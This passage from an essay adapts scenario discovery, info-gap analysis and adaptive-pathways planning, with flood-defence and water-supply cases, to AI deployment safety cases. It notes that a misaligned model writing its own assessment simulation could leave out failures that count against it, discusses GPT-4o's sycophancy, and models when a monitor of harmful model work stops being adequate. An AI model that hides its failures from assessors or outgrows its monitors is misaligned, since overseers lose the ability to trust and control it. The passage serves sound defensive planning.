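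Boxes can also be unstable. In the example, *g* at least 0.01 with *v* = $200 and *g* = 0.1 with *v* at least $20 each give a box with five failures in six futures. The first box suggests limiting spending, while the second suggests looking for widespread failures. With a slightly different sample, the algorithm could report either one, and a developer who saw only one might adopt half the protection it needs. According to the course notes *Exploratory Modeling & Scenario Discovery*, decision trees can have unstable splits too, and PRIM needs tuning.

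The usual check is to rerun the search on random subsets of the futures and count how often the same conditions reappear. Bryant and Lempert's software also reports statistics that help an analyst judge how much to trust a box. A safety case should include the alternatives that scored nearly as well, so the reviewer can see whether they point to different safeguards.

### Changing the structure of the simulation

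All these checks use the same formula, which may be wrong. To address this, the analyst builds two or more versions of the simulation with different structures, each based on a different idea of how harm develops. The analyst then runs the same futures through each version and keeps only the restrictions that work in all of them.

In the example, the share of affected sessions stays constant. Suppose instead that it doubles every day until the failure reaches every session. The number of failures rises from 7 to 15, and they now include every future in which the failure goes unnoticed for 20 days. The box with three conditions captures only 8 of the 15, so its coverage drops to 53%.

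The $2 cap no longer works. A failure that starts in one session in 1,000 and costs $2 each time loses about $2.4 million if nobody notices it for 20 days. The $20 cap with one-day detection still works, with a worst loss of $600,000. A developer who had tested only the first structure might have chosen the stricter cap, neglected detection, and had less protection as a result.

Trying two structures is better than trying one, but both of these omit the immediate loss. The choice of structures is a matter of judgement and should involve people who disagree about how the system could fail. If the same team writes every version, it will probably overlook the same things in each.

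### Exploratory modelling for AI

Exploratory modelling means simulating many possible futures without claiming to predict the real one. Proposals to use it for AI are mostly about public policy. In a series on the Effective Altruism Forum, Max Reddel suggests simulating governments, companies, civil society groups and users as separate agents that follow their own rules. An algorithm would then search for policies that perform well across tens of thousands of futures. Reddel outlines how this might work for fairness in AI systems and for existential risk, but calls the outlines very rough, and neither is a working simulation.

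A 2026 post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, proposes building an open-source simulation that AI governance think tanks could adapt. Its author had not seen any computational exploratory modelling in the field. One risk the author mentions is that think tanks using the same simulation would tend to make the same mistakes. Likewise, if several developers based their safety cases on one simulation with no term for immediate losses, all of those safety cases would have the same gap.

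No working simulation of this kind appears to exist yet for an AI deployment, but building one may be getting easier. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT 5.2 Instant to turn plain-language descriptions of a planning problem into a simulation that EMA Workbench can run. They tried this on a town that pollutes a lake and on a wind-power company that sells electricity in a competitive market. Both gave acceptable results after a few rounds of human checking and correction. The lake problem is a standard test with public code, so the language model may have seen solutions to it. The electricity problem was a better test because earlier studies had implemented it differently.

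Pei and colleagues also asked the language model to look at each problem from different perspectives, which can reveal factors that the people involved have overlooked. A developer could use this to find missing factors or to draft alternative structures. The code would be easier to check than the results, since an AI deployment has no equivalent of a river's flow records to compare the results with. The developer should also not rely on the model under assessment to write the simulation, because a misaligned model could leave out failures that would count against it.

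## Info-gap analysis: measuring how wrong the estimates can be

Info-gap analysis measures how far the best estimates can be off before the plan could exceed its loss limit. It sets no upper bound on the errors, so a developer doesn't need the ranges that scenario discovery depends on and doesn't have to claim to know the worst case. Critics reply that the result means little if the estimates are poor, and estimates of how an AI model will fail in an unfamiliar way usually are.

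### The three ingredients

Harp and Vesselinov (2018), in *Contaminant remediation decision analysis using information gap theory*, list what an analyst has to supply:

- A system model, which calculates the outcome of each plan. For the AI deployment, this is the formula for the total loss.
- An uncertainty model, which is a family of sets of possible values. Each set has a number *h*, the "horizon of uncertainty". At *h* = 0 the set contains only the best estimate. As *h* rises the sets widen, and each one contains all the smaller ones. There is no largest set.
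- A performance requirement, which here is the loss limit.

Write *u* for the uncertain factors, *U*(*h*) for the set at horizon *h*, and *L* for the loss limit. The robustness of a plan *q* is then:

*ĥ*(*q*, *L*) = max { *h* ≥ 0 : (max of Loss(*q*, *u*) over all *u* in *U*(*h*)) ≤ *L* }

The inner maximum is the plan's worst loss anywhere in the set. The outer maximum is the largest horizon at which this worst loss stays within the limit. In practice, the analyst raises *h* step by step and stops when the worst loss reaches the limit. A plan whose loss exceeds the limit even at the best estimates has no robustness.

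The analyst chooses the shape of the sets. *Application of Information Gap Decision Theory in Practical Energy Problems* (Majidi, Mohammadi-Ivatloo and Soroudi, 2019) lists eight kinds. In a simple version, each estimate can be wrong by up to a fraction *h* of its own size, so when *h* is 0.5, the set for an estimate of 20 runs from 10 to 30.

A set can also contain whole curves. Harp and Vesselinov studied a spill at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where nobody knew how fast a contaminant would seep into an aquifer that supplies a town. Their sets contained every pattern of seepage over time whose total squared deviation from the best guess stayed within a bound. One set could therefore include both a single huge pulse and a long series of small ones. A developer could treat the share of affected sessions in the same way, to allow for failures that become more common over time.

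### Robustness has a price

A stricter limit on loss always leaves less room for error in the estimates. If a developer promises that the loss will not exceed what its best estimates predict, the robustness is zero, because the slightest adverse error breaks the promise.

*Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (Troffaes and Gosling, 2011) gives an example in which a customs officer must decide how many animals to test in an imported herd of 250, without knowing the probability that any one animal is infected. Letting a disease through costs 10 million units, slaughtering the herd costs 100,000, and the cost of testing rises steeply with the number of animals tested. For each limit on the expected cost, Troffaes and Gosling looked for the number of tests that would keep the cost within that limit up to the highest probability of infection.

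| Limit on expected cost | Animals to test | Highest infection probability tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 2 | 0.02% |
| 1 million | 4 | 0.04% |
| 2 million | 6 | 0.09% |
| 3 million | 10 | 0.15% |
| 4 million | 13 | 0.22% |

The best plan changes with the limit. Ben-Haim calls this "preference reversal" in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (2012) and concludes that the right option depends on what the decision-maker needs. Someone who needs only an acceptable outcome should choose the plan that secures it over the widest range of error, even if another plan has a better predicted result. Ben-Haim calls this "robust-satisficing". It suits a safety case because the case has to show that losses stay below a limit, and a predicted loss of $4,000 instead of $6,000 doesn't help show that.

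Info-gap theory has a companion measure, opportuneness, which is how wrong the estimates would have to be before an unexpectedly good outcome became possible. Ben-Haim says that analysts of technological safety mostly care about robustness, but that opportuneness can break a tie between two equally robust plans.

### A reservoir in Cornwall

Water companies in England and Wales plan at least 25 years ahead and add a safety margin, called headroom, to their forecasts of demand. They calculate it by giving each uncertain factor a probability distribution, combining the distributions and picking a percentile. In *Using Information-Gap Decision Theory for Water Resources Planning Under Severe Uncertainty*, Korteling, Dessai and Kapelan (2012) wanted to know what happens to a plan beyond that percentile.

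Korteling and colleagues modelled the Drift reservoir, which holds 1,200 megalitres and meets about 89% of the demand around Penzance. They compared 81 options, including a larger reservoir, transfers from the surrounding region, more efficient use, and household systems that collect rainwater or reuse "greywater" (lightly used household water). For each option they simulated 25 years of operation, then repeated the simulation with every factor a little worse each time: a drier climate, faster growth in demand, fewer households adopting the new equipment. Each step moved every factor by a tenth of its assumed range, so level 10 was the edge of the range. The companies' own method used only about level 5. Korteling and colleagues also pushed four of the factors beyond level 10, until the simulated reservoir ran dry.

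Most options performed reasonably well up to about level 5, where efficiency alone and two of the rainwater options failed. Several others, including a 200-megalitre enlargement of the reservoir, failed before level 10. The options that survived past level 10 were enlargements of 300 or 400 megalitres, rainwater and greywater systems in 75% of homes, and regional transfers combined with either efficiency or greywater reuse in half of homes. Transfers with efficiency failed at about level 12, while rainwater and greywater systems in 75% of homes lasted until level 14.

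The study also found preference reversals, which a planner who stopped at level 5 would have missed. Under a strict limit on shortages, rainwater and greywater in 75% of homes tolerated more error than the 200-megalitre enlargement, but under a looser limit the enlargement was briefly more robust before it failed.

Korteling and colleagues point out a weakness in their procedure, which makes every factor worse at once along a single path. They are not certain that the same options would perform best if supply and demand changed in different patterns. The same doubt applies to the AI example, where the errors in two factors might grow at different rates.

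An analyst can use probabilities alongside info-gap analysis. *Information-gap analysis of flood model uncertainties and regional frequency analysis* (Hine and Hall, 2010) used ordinary statistics for the natural variation in floods on the River Trent and info-gap sets for gaps in knowledge. A developer could divide its uncertainties the same way. It could use its good records of daily traffic to estimate the probability of a busy day, and an info-gap set for how long an unfamiliar failure goes unnoticed, which it has no good records of.

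### The staged and wide releases compared

Ben-Haim describes an "innovation dilemma", in which one option promises a better result but people know much less about it. The wide release is such an option, because its small advantage under the best estimates comes from an automatic detector that has never encountered an unfamiliar failure.

Suppose that in both releases the share of affected sessions grows with the horizon as *g* = 0.001(1 + *h*). In the staged release, people notice failures, and their delay grows in proportion: *D* = 2(1 + *h*) days. In the wide release, engineers tuned the detector on failures they already knew about, so its delay starts very low but grows quickly: *D* = 0.1 + 4*h* days. The cost per affected session stays at $20, and the time needed to stop a failure doesn't change either. The worst losses at horizon *h* are then:

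Staged release: 2,000 × (1 + *h*) × (3 + 2*h*)

Wide release: 20,000 × (1 + *h*) × (0.2 + 4*h*)

| Horizon *h* | Staged release | Wide release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| 1 | $20,000 | $168,000 |
| 3 | $72,000 | $976,000 |
| 5 | $156,000 | $2.42 million |
| 10 | $506,000 | $8.84 million |
| 15 | $1.06 million | $19.3 million |

The two curves cross at *h* = 1/38, or about 0.026, where both releases lose about $6,270. So the wide release keeps its advantage only if the estimates are almost exactly right. Setting each formula equal to a loss limit and solving for *h* gives the robustness:

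| Loss limit | Staged release | Wide release |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | None | 0.01 |
| $10,000 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| $100,000 | 3.8 | 0.7 |
| $1 million | 14.6 | 3.0 |

A developer with a $5,000 limit would have to choose the wide release, even though that release would have almost no margin for error. At the actual limit of $1 million, the staged release tolerates nearly five times as much error as the wide release.

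### What the reversal supports

A safety case should translate the horizon back into quantities that somebody can measure, since few readers will know what to make of "robustness 14.6". Rounded down, the results support these two statements about a failure that costs $20 per affected session:

- The staged release stays within $1 million if the failure affects at most 1.5% of sessions and people notice it within 31 days.
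- The wide release stays within $1 million if the failure affects at most 0.4% of sessions and someone or something notices it within 12 days.

The comparison between the releases depends heavily on how fast the detector's delay is assumed to grow. The figure of four days per unit of *h* is invented, and a real developer might have little more evidence for theirs. If the delay grew only in proportion to its starting value, as 0.1(1 + *h*), the wide release would have a robustness of 20.9. The curves would never cross, and the wide release would be better at every horizon. If the delay grew by one day per unit of *h*, the wide release's robustness would be 6.5.

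Each unit of *h* adds 0.1% of sessions to the failure and two days to the delay in the staged release. If the same unit adds more than about 0.21 days (five hours) to the detector's delay, the staged release is more robust at the $1 million limit. This break-even point is more useful to a reviewer than the original result because it shows that the four-day figure could be wrong by a factor of almost 20 without changing the choice.

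Another fair objection to the formula is that, at *h* = 3, it assigns the wide release a delay of 12.1 days and the staged release only 8, although the same people could be watching both. But if failures are never noticed later in the wide release than in the staged release, the wide release's robustness rises only to about 4.0, because it still has ten times the traffic.

If the developer plants harmless failures to measure the detector's delay, a team that didn't build the detector should design them, because the detector will do well on the kinds of failure its own engineers had in mind.

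*h* is still not a probability. Ben-Haim argues that the more robust plan is often also the more likely to succeed, "though not invariably", and gives a simple case. Suppose a decision-maker knows exactly what the familiar option will deliver. If that meets the requirement, the familiar option is certain to succeed. If it doesn't, switching to the new option can't be worse. So the decision-maker can choose an option at least as likely to succeed as the other without knowing any probabilities.

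Something similar holds for the two releases if a single error determines both outcomes. Any *h* small enough for the wide release to stay within its limit is also small enough for the staged release, so the staged release is at least as likely to succeed, whatever the probabilities are. But the argument fails if the detector's error is separate from the human error. The info-gap result does not rule out a detector that handles unfamiliar failures very well while the people watching the staged release miss them for months.

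### Sniedovich's objections

Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher, has been info-gap theory's most persistent critic. Sniedovich (2022) traces the objections to a 2006 report. The two main objections appear in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2008), which calls info-gap a "voodoo decision theory".

The more serious objection is that the analysis is local. Info-gap theory is meant for severe uncertainty, in which the best estimate may be little better than a wild guess. If so, the true value is no more likely to lie near the estimate than far from it. The method works outwards from the estimate and stops at the first failure, so it may never examine most of the possible values. A plan can therefore be robust near the estimate and fragile everywhere else, or the reverse. Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision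 theory* (2011) identifies info-gap's measure of robustness with the "radius of stability", which other fields use to test the effect of small disturbances.

The reverse case is easy to construct. Imagine two ways of monitoring the staged release, again with a cost of $20 per affected session:

- **Alarm.** An alarm stops any failure above 1% of sessions within five hours, but smaller failures run for 100 days.
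- **Inspection.** Every failure runs for 25 days, whatever its size.

Starting from the estimate of 0.1%, the alarm plan first breaks the $1 million limit when a failure affects more than 0.5% of sessions, so its robustness is 4. The inspection plan first breaks the limit above 2%, so its robustness is 19. Inspection therefore ranks higher under info-gap analysis. But the alarm plan is unsafe only between 0.5% and 1%, while the inspection plan is unsafe from 2% to 100%. If the developer has no idea how large a failure might be, the alarm looks like the better choice.

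Sniedovich also objects that info-gap robustness is not new. He argues that it is a simple case of maximin, the rule of choosing the plan with the best worst case, which Abraham Wald put into modern form in 1945.

### Replies from Ben-Haim and Burgman

Ben-Haim answers that worst-case analysis and info-gap analysis address different questions and need different information. To work out how bad things can get, a worst-case analyst must be able to name a meaningful worst case. An info-gap analyst instead asks how wrong the models can be before the outcome becomes unacceptable, which makes sense even when nobody can bound the error.

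In the AI example, the worst possible share of affected sessions is 100%. At that share, the staged release would lose $2 million in the single day it needs to stop a failure, and the wide release would lose $4 million even if its detector worked perfectly. A worst-case analysis would therefore rule out both releases without helping the developer choose between them.

Ben-Haim replies that whether the analysis is local depends on its result. Confidence is justified only near the estimates if the robustness is small, but extends over a wide area if it is large. In the latter case, the analyst must still judge whether the robustness is large enough.

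This reply is only partly convincing. A plan that survives a fifteenfold error has been tested against more than small disturbances. But a robustness of 14.6 covers only failures in up to about 1.6% of sessions and delays of up to 31 days. A faulty update could exceed the first limit, and the false police tip exceeded the second. An analyst also can't judge from the theory alone whether 14.6 is large. That requires some idea of which errors are plausible, which the method was supposed to do without.

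Some users of info-gap analysis have supplied the missing assumption themselves. In a passage that Sniedovich quotes, Hine and Hall assume that the true value will to some extent cluster around the central estimate. Sniedovich objects that this assumption appears nowhere in Ben-Haim's theory. Safety case writers who rely on it should state it as a claim and give evidence for it, so that a reviewer can challenge it.

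The ecologist Mark Burgman defended info-gap analysis more modestly in 2008, arguing that a decision-maker eventually has to settle on a plan and a model, and that it is then useful to know how far reality can depart from the model before the plan fails. Sniedovich replied that ecologists had been using the method more ambitiously, to find the best decision under severe uncertainty. He may have been right, but Burgman's version is close to what a safety case needs. The developer already has a plan and a set of estimates, and the reviewer wants to know how wrong the estimates can be before the plan fails.

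### The link to imprecise probability

Troffaes and Gosling clarified the mathematics of info-gap analysis by comparing it with imprecise probability, which represents ignorance by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. As *h* rises, the set includes more distributions.

Γ-minimax, a rule for choosing under imprecise probability, selects the plan whose worst expected loss across the set is smallest. Troffaes and Gosling proved that info-gap analysis selects the same plans when the smallest achievable worst-case loss at horizon *h* equals the loss limit and is increasing at *h*. Both conditions hold for the staged release at 14.6.

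The two rules can disagree when a condition fails. If losses jump suddenly past the limit, info-gap analysis can rate two plans as equally robust although one always has lower losses. If losses stay flat for a while, Γ-minimax can fail to reflect that one plan tolerates twice as much error. Troffaes and Gosling think any reasonable person would prefer Γ-minimax in their example of a jump and info-gap in their example of a flat stretch.

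A weaker rule, maximality, rejects a plan only if some alternative has a lower expected loss under every distribution in the set. Under mild conditions, every info-gap choice passes this test, but other plans may pass too. In the herd example with a cost limit of 3 million, the info-gap choice is to test ten animals, but testing any number from one to ten passes the maximality test.

Maximality allows both AI releases as well, because the wide release is cheaper if the estimates are right. A developer can therefore claim only that the staged release meets the limit over a wider range of errors, not that it is better under every reasonable set of beliefs.

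### How the method has fared in ecology

In *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory*, Hayes, Barry and colleagues (2013) reviewed the method's applications in ecology and advised managers not to use it by default. They raised four concerns: its sensitivity to the initial estimates, its restriction to local analysis, arbitrary choices about how errors grow, and ad hoc appeals to plausibility.

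All four apply to the AI example. The alarm plan illustrates the local nature of the analysis, the detector's delay is an arbitrary choice, and the judgement that 14.6 is large enough relies on plausibility. The results also depend on the initial estimates. If the developer had started from 0.5% of sessions instead of 0.1%, the robustness of the staged release would fall from 14.6 to 5.8, and that of the wide release from 3.0 to 1.1. The staged release would still be more robust, but the apparent margin would shrink by more than half.

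Hayes and colleagues also found that ecologists applied info-gap analysis almost exclusively to uncertain parameters and typically ignored both errors in the model's structure and dependence between parameters, which can be just as severe.

The analysis above varied the other parameters in the AI formula but held the cost at $20 per session. Scenario discovery had varied the cost too, and found that a failure in 1% of sessions costs $1.2 million if each failed session costs $200 and nobody notices for five days. That share and that delay are both well within the staged release's supposed margin. If the cost also grows, as 20(1 + *h*), the robustness falls to 5.1 for the staged release and 1.7 for the wide release. A reviewer should therefore list the factors that an analyst held fixed, and should never compare robustness figures from analyses that varied different factors.

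### Harms that the formula leaves out

Ben-Haim gives a reason to expect harms that no model includes. People and organisations, including attackers, change their behaviour when they learn something new, and nobody can know in advance what they will discover. Models based on past behaviour therefore cannot predict all future behaviour.

Info-gap analysis measures only the errors that its sets contain. Like scenario discovery, it can cover an unforeseen hazard that acts through the formula's factors, as long as the resulting errors fall within the horizon *h*. It does not cover a hazard that causes loss directly, without changing those factors, however large *h* becomes.

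Adding a term for immediate loss is of limited help. The developer's best estimate of a harm that nobody has thought of is probably zero, and if errors grow in proportion to the estimate, the term stays at zero at every horizon. It therefore has to grow by a fixed amount per unit of *h*. The robustness of the staged release falls from 14.6 to 10.0 if that amount is $50,000, and to 0.5 if it is $2 million. The developer has no evidence for either figure, so the result would mostly reflect a guess.

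Reporting how much of the loss limit remains unused is more informative. At *h* = 3, the worst loss in the formula is $72,000 for the staged release and $976,000 for the wide release. That leaves room for a further loss, from any cause, of $928,000 under the staged release but only $24,000 under the wide release. This is a good reason to prefer the staged release, but it doesn't show that an unforeseen loss would be smaller than $928,000. The developer needs separate evidence for that, such as an enforced limit on total payments, or has to exclude immediate losses from the safety claim.

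## Adaptive pathways: preparing the next action before an assumption fails

Scenario discovery and info-gap analysis are both ways to evaluate a fixed plan. But a deployment keeps changing as users find new uses for the model, attackers learn, and the developer adds tools. A release with a wide margin for error in January may have very little left by June. In dynamic adaptive pathways, the planner treats every safeguard as temporary, estimates when it will stop being good enough, and prepares the next one before then.

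### The procedure

Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, combined two older methods, one for mapping possible sequences of actions and one for monitoring a plan and correcting it. Their procedure has eight steps:

1. Describe the system, its objectives and the main uncertainties, and define success as a set of measurable targets.
2. Simulate futures in which nobody takes any new action, and find where they miss the targets.
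3. Collect possible actions.
4. Estimate when each action would stop meeting the targets, and drop the ones that don't work.
5. Arrange the rest into pathways, in which a new action starts once the previous one is no longer good enough.
6. Choose two to four pathways that suit people with different priorities.
7. Decide which quantities to watch (signposts), which values should prompt a response (triggers), and what the response will be (contingency actions).
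8. Write the plan, which states what to do now, what to do now to keep later actions possible, and what can wait.

The planner then carries out the immediate actions, starts monitoring, and holds back the other actions until a trigger occurs.

The fourth step is to find adaptation tipping points, the conditions at which a measure no longer meets its objective. Haasnoot and colleagues call the date of a tipping point the measure's "sell-by date". This date varies between simulated futures and only has to be roughly right, for example 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest.

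The map of pathways is drawn like a metro map, where each line is an action and each interchange is a point where the planner can switch to another. In one hypothetical example, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years. Actions A and D would then work for the rest of the century in every scenario, B would last only about five years, and C would fail in just one scenario. A scorecard next to the map compares the pathways' costs and side effects, so a planner can weigh the savings from choosing C against the risk of having to switch later.

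Contingency actions come in several types. For the staged release, a corrective action might lower the limit on what the model can spend in a session. A defensive action protects the plan without changing it, for example by retraining the staff who look for failures. A capitalizing action takes advantage of good news, perhaps by allowing more traffic after a year of fast detection. If the plan's assumptions have clearly failed, the planner has to reassess the whole plan.

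There is little direct evidence that the method produces better decisions. Haasnoot and colleagues describe their Rhine delta case as a first tentative test with many simplifications. They also cite an older argument that monitoring one plan can't prove that a planning method works unless a competing plan runs in parallel. That comparison is hard to arrange because the Netherlands has only one Rhine delta.

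### Lead time and lock-in

A trigger has to come at least one lead time before the tipping point. The lead time is the time needed to notice the signal, agree on a response, and build and test it. If a safeguard will fail in ten months and its replacement takes a year, the developer has already missed the trigger.

Lock-in happens when an early action rules out a later one. The Rhine case concerns the IJsselmeer, a large lake that stores fresh water for dry summers. Haasnoot and colleagues estimated that the existing system would meet its targets for about 30 years, and that improvements would add about ten more. As the sea rises, the Dutch could let the lake rise too, so that it still drains into the sea by gravity, or hold it at its present level and install very large pumps. Both would prevent floods, but a higher lake would also store more water for droughts, and choosing the pumps would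 rule out that extra storage.

A wide release can cause lock-in too. Once hospitals or banks depend on a model, withdrawing it also causes harm, so the developer will hesitate to do it. The eighth step of the procedure, taking actions now that keep later ones possible, is useful here. A developer could keep the previous model running, write contracts that allow it to suspend the service at short notice, or limit the release to customers who have shown that they can work without the model for a day.

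### Which assumptions the plan depends on

The monitoring half of the method comes from assumption-based planning, which RAND developed for the US military. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar starts with a finished plan and lists its assumptions. An assumption is "load-bearing" if the plan's success depends heavily on it and "vulnerable" if future events could overturn it. The planner concentrates on assumptions that are both. The table applies this to the staged release.

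| Assumption | Load-bearing? | Vulnerable? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic stays at or below 100,000 sessions a day. | Yes | No, because the developer controls it |
| Staff notice a failure within a month. | Yes | Yes |
| A failure costs about $20 in each affected session. | Yes | Yes, especially if the model gets new tools |
| Most users write in English. | Apparently not | Yes |

For each load-bearing, vulnerable assumption, Dewar recommends a signpost, a shaping action that makes the assumption more likely to hold, and a hedging action that prepares for its failure. For the second row, the signpost could be the time staff take to find a planted failure. Hiring more staff would be a shaping action, and capping spending would be a hedging action because it limits the loss even if nobody notices a failure for two months.

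Hedging actions are harder to think of. Dewar advises imagining that the assumption has failed and then asking what preparation would have helped. An author who has spent weeks arguing that an assumption is true may find this difficult, so someone else should probably do it.

The last row of the table shows why it helps to write down even dull assumptions. If the staff who read complaints know only English, a failure that affects mostly Portuguese speakers could continue for months, so the assumption is load-bearing. Dewar says that planners who use the method typically find one or two important assumptions they had never stated. In late 2000, the head of planning at a manufacturer learned through the method that the company's plans assumed the economy would keep booming. The market turned before the company had fully considered a downturn.

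Dewar recommends showing outsiders the list of load-bearing assumptions and telling them it contains every one the planners could think of, because a fresh reader may spot an obvious omission. He also accepts that no planner can identify every way a plan could fail. So a list of assumptions can be incomplete, just as a list of hazards can, though it may be shorter and easier to check because it describes a plan the planners wrote themselves.

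### The Thames Barrier

The best-known plan built this way is Thames Estuary 2100, which covers London's flood defences. It dates from 2012, and the Environment Agency, the public body responsible for flood defence in England, runs it with local partners. According to the Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, the defences include 330 kilometres of walls and embankments and nine major barriers and gates. The Agency closes the Thames Barrier when it forecasts a tide that would overtop the walls upstream.

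The barrier could reach its tipping point through overuse before the sea is too high for it. Brand and Haigh explain that closures must average no more than 50 a year to leave enough time for maintenance. According to e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, the barrier closed four times in the 1980s, 35 times in the 1990s and about 75 times in each of the next two decades. It will close much more often as high tides rise. The London Climate Change Partnership (2021) lists the plan's other thresholds. One is crossed when the water level with a 0.1% chance of occurring at the barrier in any year is more than 6.5 metres above the national reference level. The Agency has to finish each set of improvements before the water reaches the relevant threshold.

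The Agency has seven options for the barrier:

- It could upgrade the existing barrier, either directly or after creating four areas to store flood water.
- It could build a new barrier with one set of gates at either of two sites downstream.
- It could build a barrier with two sets of gates and locks at either site, or convert the existing barrier to that design.

The first four of these options have very similar balances of costs and benefits. Current projections of sea-level rise don't justify the cost of the last three, but the Agency expects to need a barrier with two sets of gates by 2120 whichever option it chooses first. Together, the pathways could cope with more than four metres of sea-level rise, according to the London Climate Change Partnership.

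To keep all seven options open until it chooses, the Agency needs rights to land for each, in an area where land is in very high demand.

The Environment Agency checks the indicators for the Thames Estuary 2100 plan every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. The indicators include the number of people and homes in the estuary and the condition of the defences. By 2021, monitoring had shown that sea-level rise in the estuary was accelerating and that defences were deteriorating faster. The Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists what the first full review changed.

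| | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise upstream defences by | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose an option for the barrier by | 2050 | 2040 |
| Time to plan downstream upgrades | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |
| Options for the barrier | Two favourites | All open |

Two of these changes concern lead time. The Agency expects to need the chosen option in operation by 2070, so it now allows 30 years for planning and construction instead of 20. It had also underestimated how long it would take to plan the downstream work. The plan still worked fairly well after both corrections because it fixes the heights the defences must reach but allows the dates to change.

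In August 2026, officials told the *Financial Times* that the Thames Barrier would need replacing between 2050 and 2060, at a cost of at least £20 billion, according to the IET's *Thames Barrier may need £20bn replacement decades earlier than predicted*. Greenwich Wire (2026) attributes this to the gates being used more often than the Agency had anticipated. If a replacement still takes 30 years, it must be chosen by some date between 2020 and 2030, but the Agency's published deadline for choosing is 2040. A faster project may be possible, but monitoring can reveal a tipping point decades ahead and still leave too little time for the planned response.

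The Agency can also postpone the tipping point. According to the Environment Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary*, it plans to stop closing the barrier for smaller river floods. This will reduce wear on the barrier but increase flood risk in parts of west London, where the Agency says it will find other protection. Raising the upstream walls would also reduce closures. Carbon Brief's *Thames Barrier's extraordinary year prompts government to reconsider long-term flood plans* says such links between defences make it hard to predict when the next threshold will arrive. Similarly, if a signpost in an AI safety case improves after the developer changes a policy, a reviewer should check whether the risk has fallen or has moved to people the signpost doesn't count.

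### Signals that arrive too late

The number of barrier closures is an unusually good signpost because anyone can count them. Dutch flood protection is harder to monitor because the law sets it as a yearly probability, for example that a critical water level should occur no more than once in 1,250 years. If climate change doubled that probability, the chance of seeing the critical level at least once in 50 years would rise from about 4% to about 8%. Observers would most likely see nothing in either case, so a trigger that waits for the event itself is almost useless.

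Natural variation makes milder signals hard to interpret too, since a run of wet winters may be the start of a trend or just chance. Haasnoot and two co-authors returned to this problem in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate change* (2018), using the Dutch Delta Programme as their case. They judge a signal partly by whether it is measurable, comes early enough, and would convince the people who have to act.

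Planners therefore look for a quantity that changes earlier and more steadily than the one they care about. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016) lists mean sea level as its first indicator because it helps show when the defences will need raising. An AI developer can't wait for catastrophes either, so it has to find an indicator that changes before they happen.

### A pathway for one AI safeguard

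Capability is the obvious candidate. The evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

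Suppose a developer has an automatic monitor that reliably catches a model doing harmful work, as long as the model's horizon is no more than 200 hours. (This figure and the others about the monitor are invented.) The horizon has to double about 2.9 times to get from 27 hours to 200, so the monitor should last about 10.4 months. If a replacement takes six months to build and test, the developer has to start when the horizon is:

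Trigger = 200 ÷ 2^(6 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 63 hours

The 63-hour trigger is about 4.4 months away. But if horizons start doubling every 2.5 months, the monitor lasts 7.2 months and the trigger has to drop to about 38 hours, which is roughly five weeks away. A developer that kept the 63-hour trigger would then have no adequate monitor for almost two months.

The lead time also has to include the gap between measurements. A developer that measures the horizon every three months may discover that the horizon passed the trigger almost three months ago.

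| Lead time | Trigger if horizons double every 3.6 months | Trigger if they double every 2.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months (replacement only) | 63 hours | 38 hours |
| 9 months (with measurements every 3 months) | 35 hours | 16 hours, already passed |
| 12 months (with measurements every 6 months) | 20 hours, already passed | 7 hours, already passed |

If the developer measures every six months, it should start building the replacement monitor today, even at the slower rate. Testing more often would gain several months in this case, and it is much cheaper than building a monitor faster.

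The 200-hour limit may be wrong too. Each halving of the limit shortens the monitor's useful life by one doubling period. If the monitor works only up to 100 hours, it lasts 6.8 months at the slower rate, and the developer has less than a month before it must start on the replacement.

The replacement monitor will eventually become inadequate too. Suppose it works up to 800 hours, which is two more doublings. At the slower rate, that adds 7.2 months, and the developer has to start on a third monitor about five weeks after the second becomes necessary. At the faster rate, it adds only five months, which is less than the time needed to build the third. The developer would then have to work on two monitors at once or switch to a different kind of action.

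A complete pathway therefore needs a quick fallback. The developer might prepare a limit, which it could impose within two weeks, on how long the model can work without a person's approval. A second trigger at 150 hours would leave about six weeks at the slower rate and about a month at the faster one. If the new monitor isn't ready by then, the limit takes effect. Customers with long jobs would be unhappy, so the developer should tell them about the fallback when they sign up.

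METR's time horizon may not match the safeguard well. It is based largely on software tasks, and it measures the length of task a model completes half the time. An attacker who can retry needs a much lower success rate. A model that succeeds at a harmful task 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. The developer should test its monitor against repeated attempts and set the limit based on the results.

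### Watching for hazards that nobody has listed

Capability is a doubtful signpost for an unknown hazard. It helps only if the harm becomes possible as the model improves and the improvement shows up on the chosen tests. An update that had looked good in standard tests made GPT-4o sycophantic. A faulty software patch could cause large losses without any change in the model's time horizon.

Signposts based on what happens in use depend less on knowing the cause. One is the share of recent incidents that belong to a type nobody had recorded before, which a developer can estimate from the types seen only once. Another is the number of anomalies that staff investigated and could not explain. The developer could also watch total refunds or the time staff take to find planted failures.

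The trigger should depend on how much disruption false alarms cause. Suppose unexplained anomalies normally arrive at random, averaging one a week, and a new hazard would raise the average to three.

| Trigger | False alarms in a normal year | Average wait once the rate has risen |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more in a week | About 4 | 1.7 weeks |
| 4 or more in a week | About 1 | 2.8 weeks |

Four false alarms a year seem tolerable if each one leads two engineers to investigate, but not if each one shuts down the service. It would make sense to use the lower trigger to start an investigation and the higher one to cut traffic. These rates assume that staff keep recording anomalies in the same way, so a reviewer should check whether staff have started labelling cases "user error" that they would previously have labelled "unexplained".

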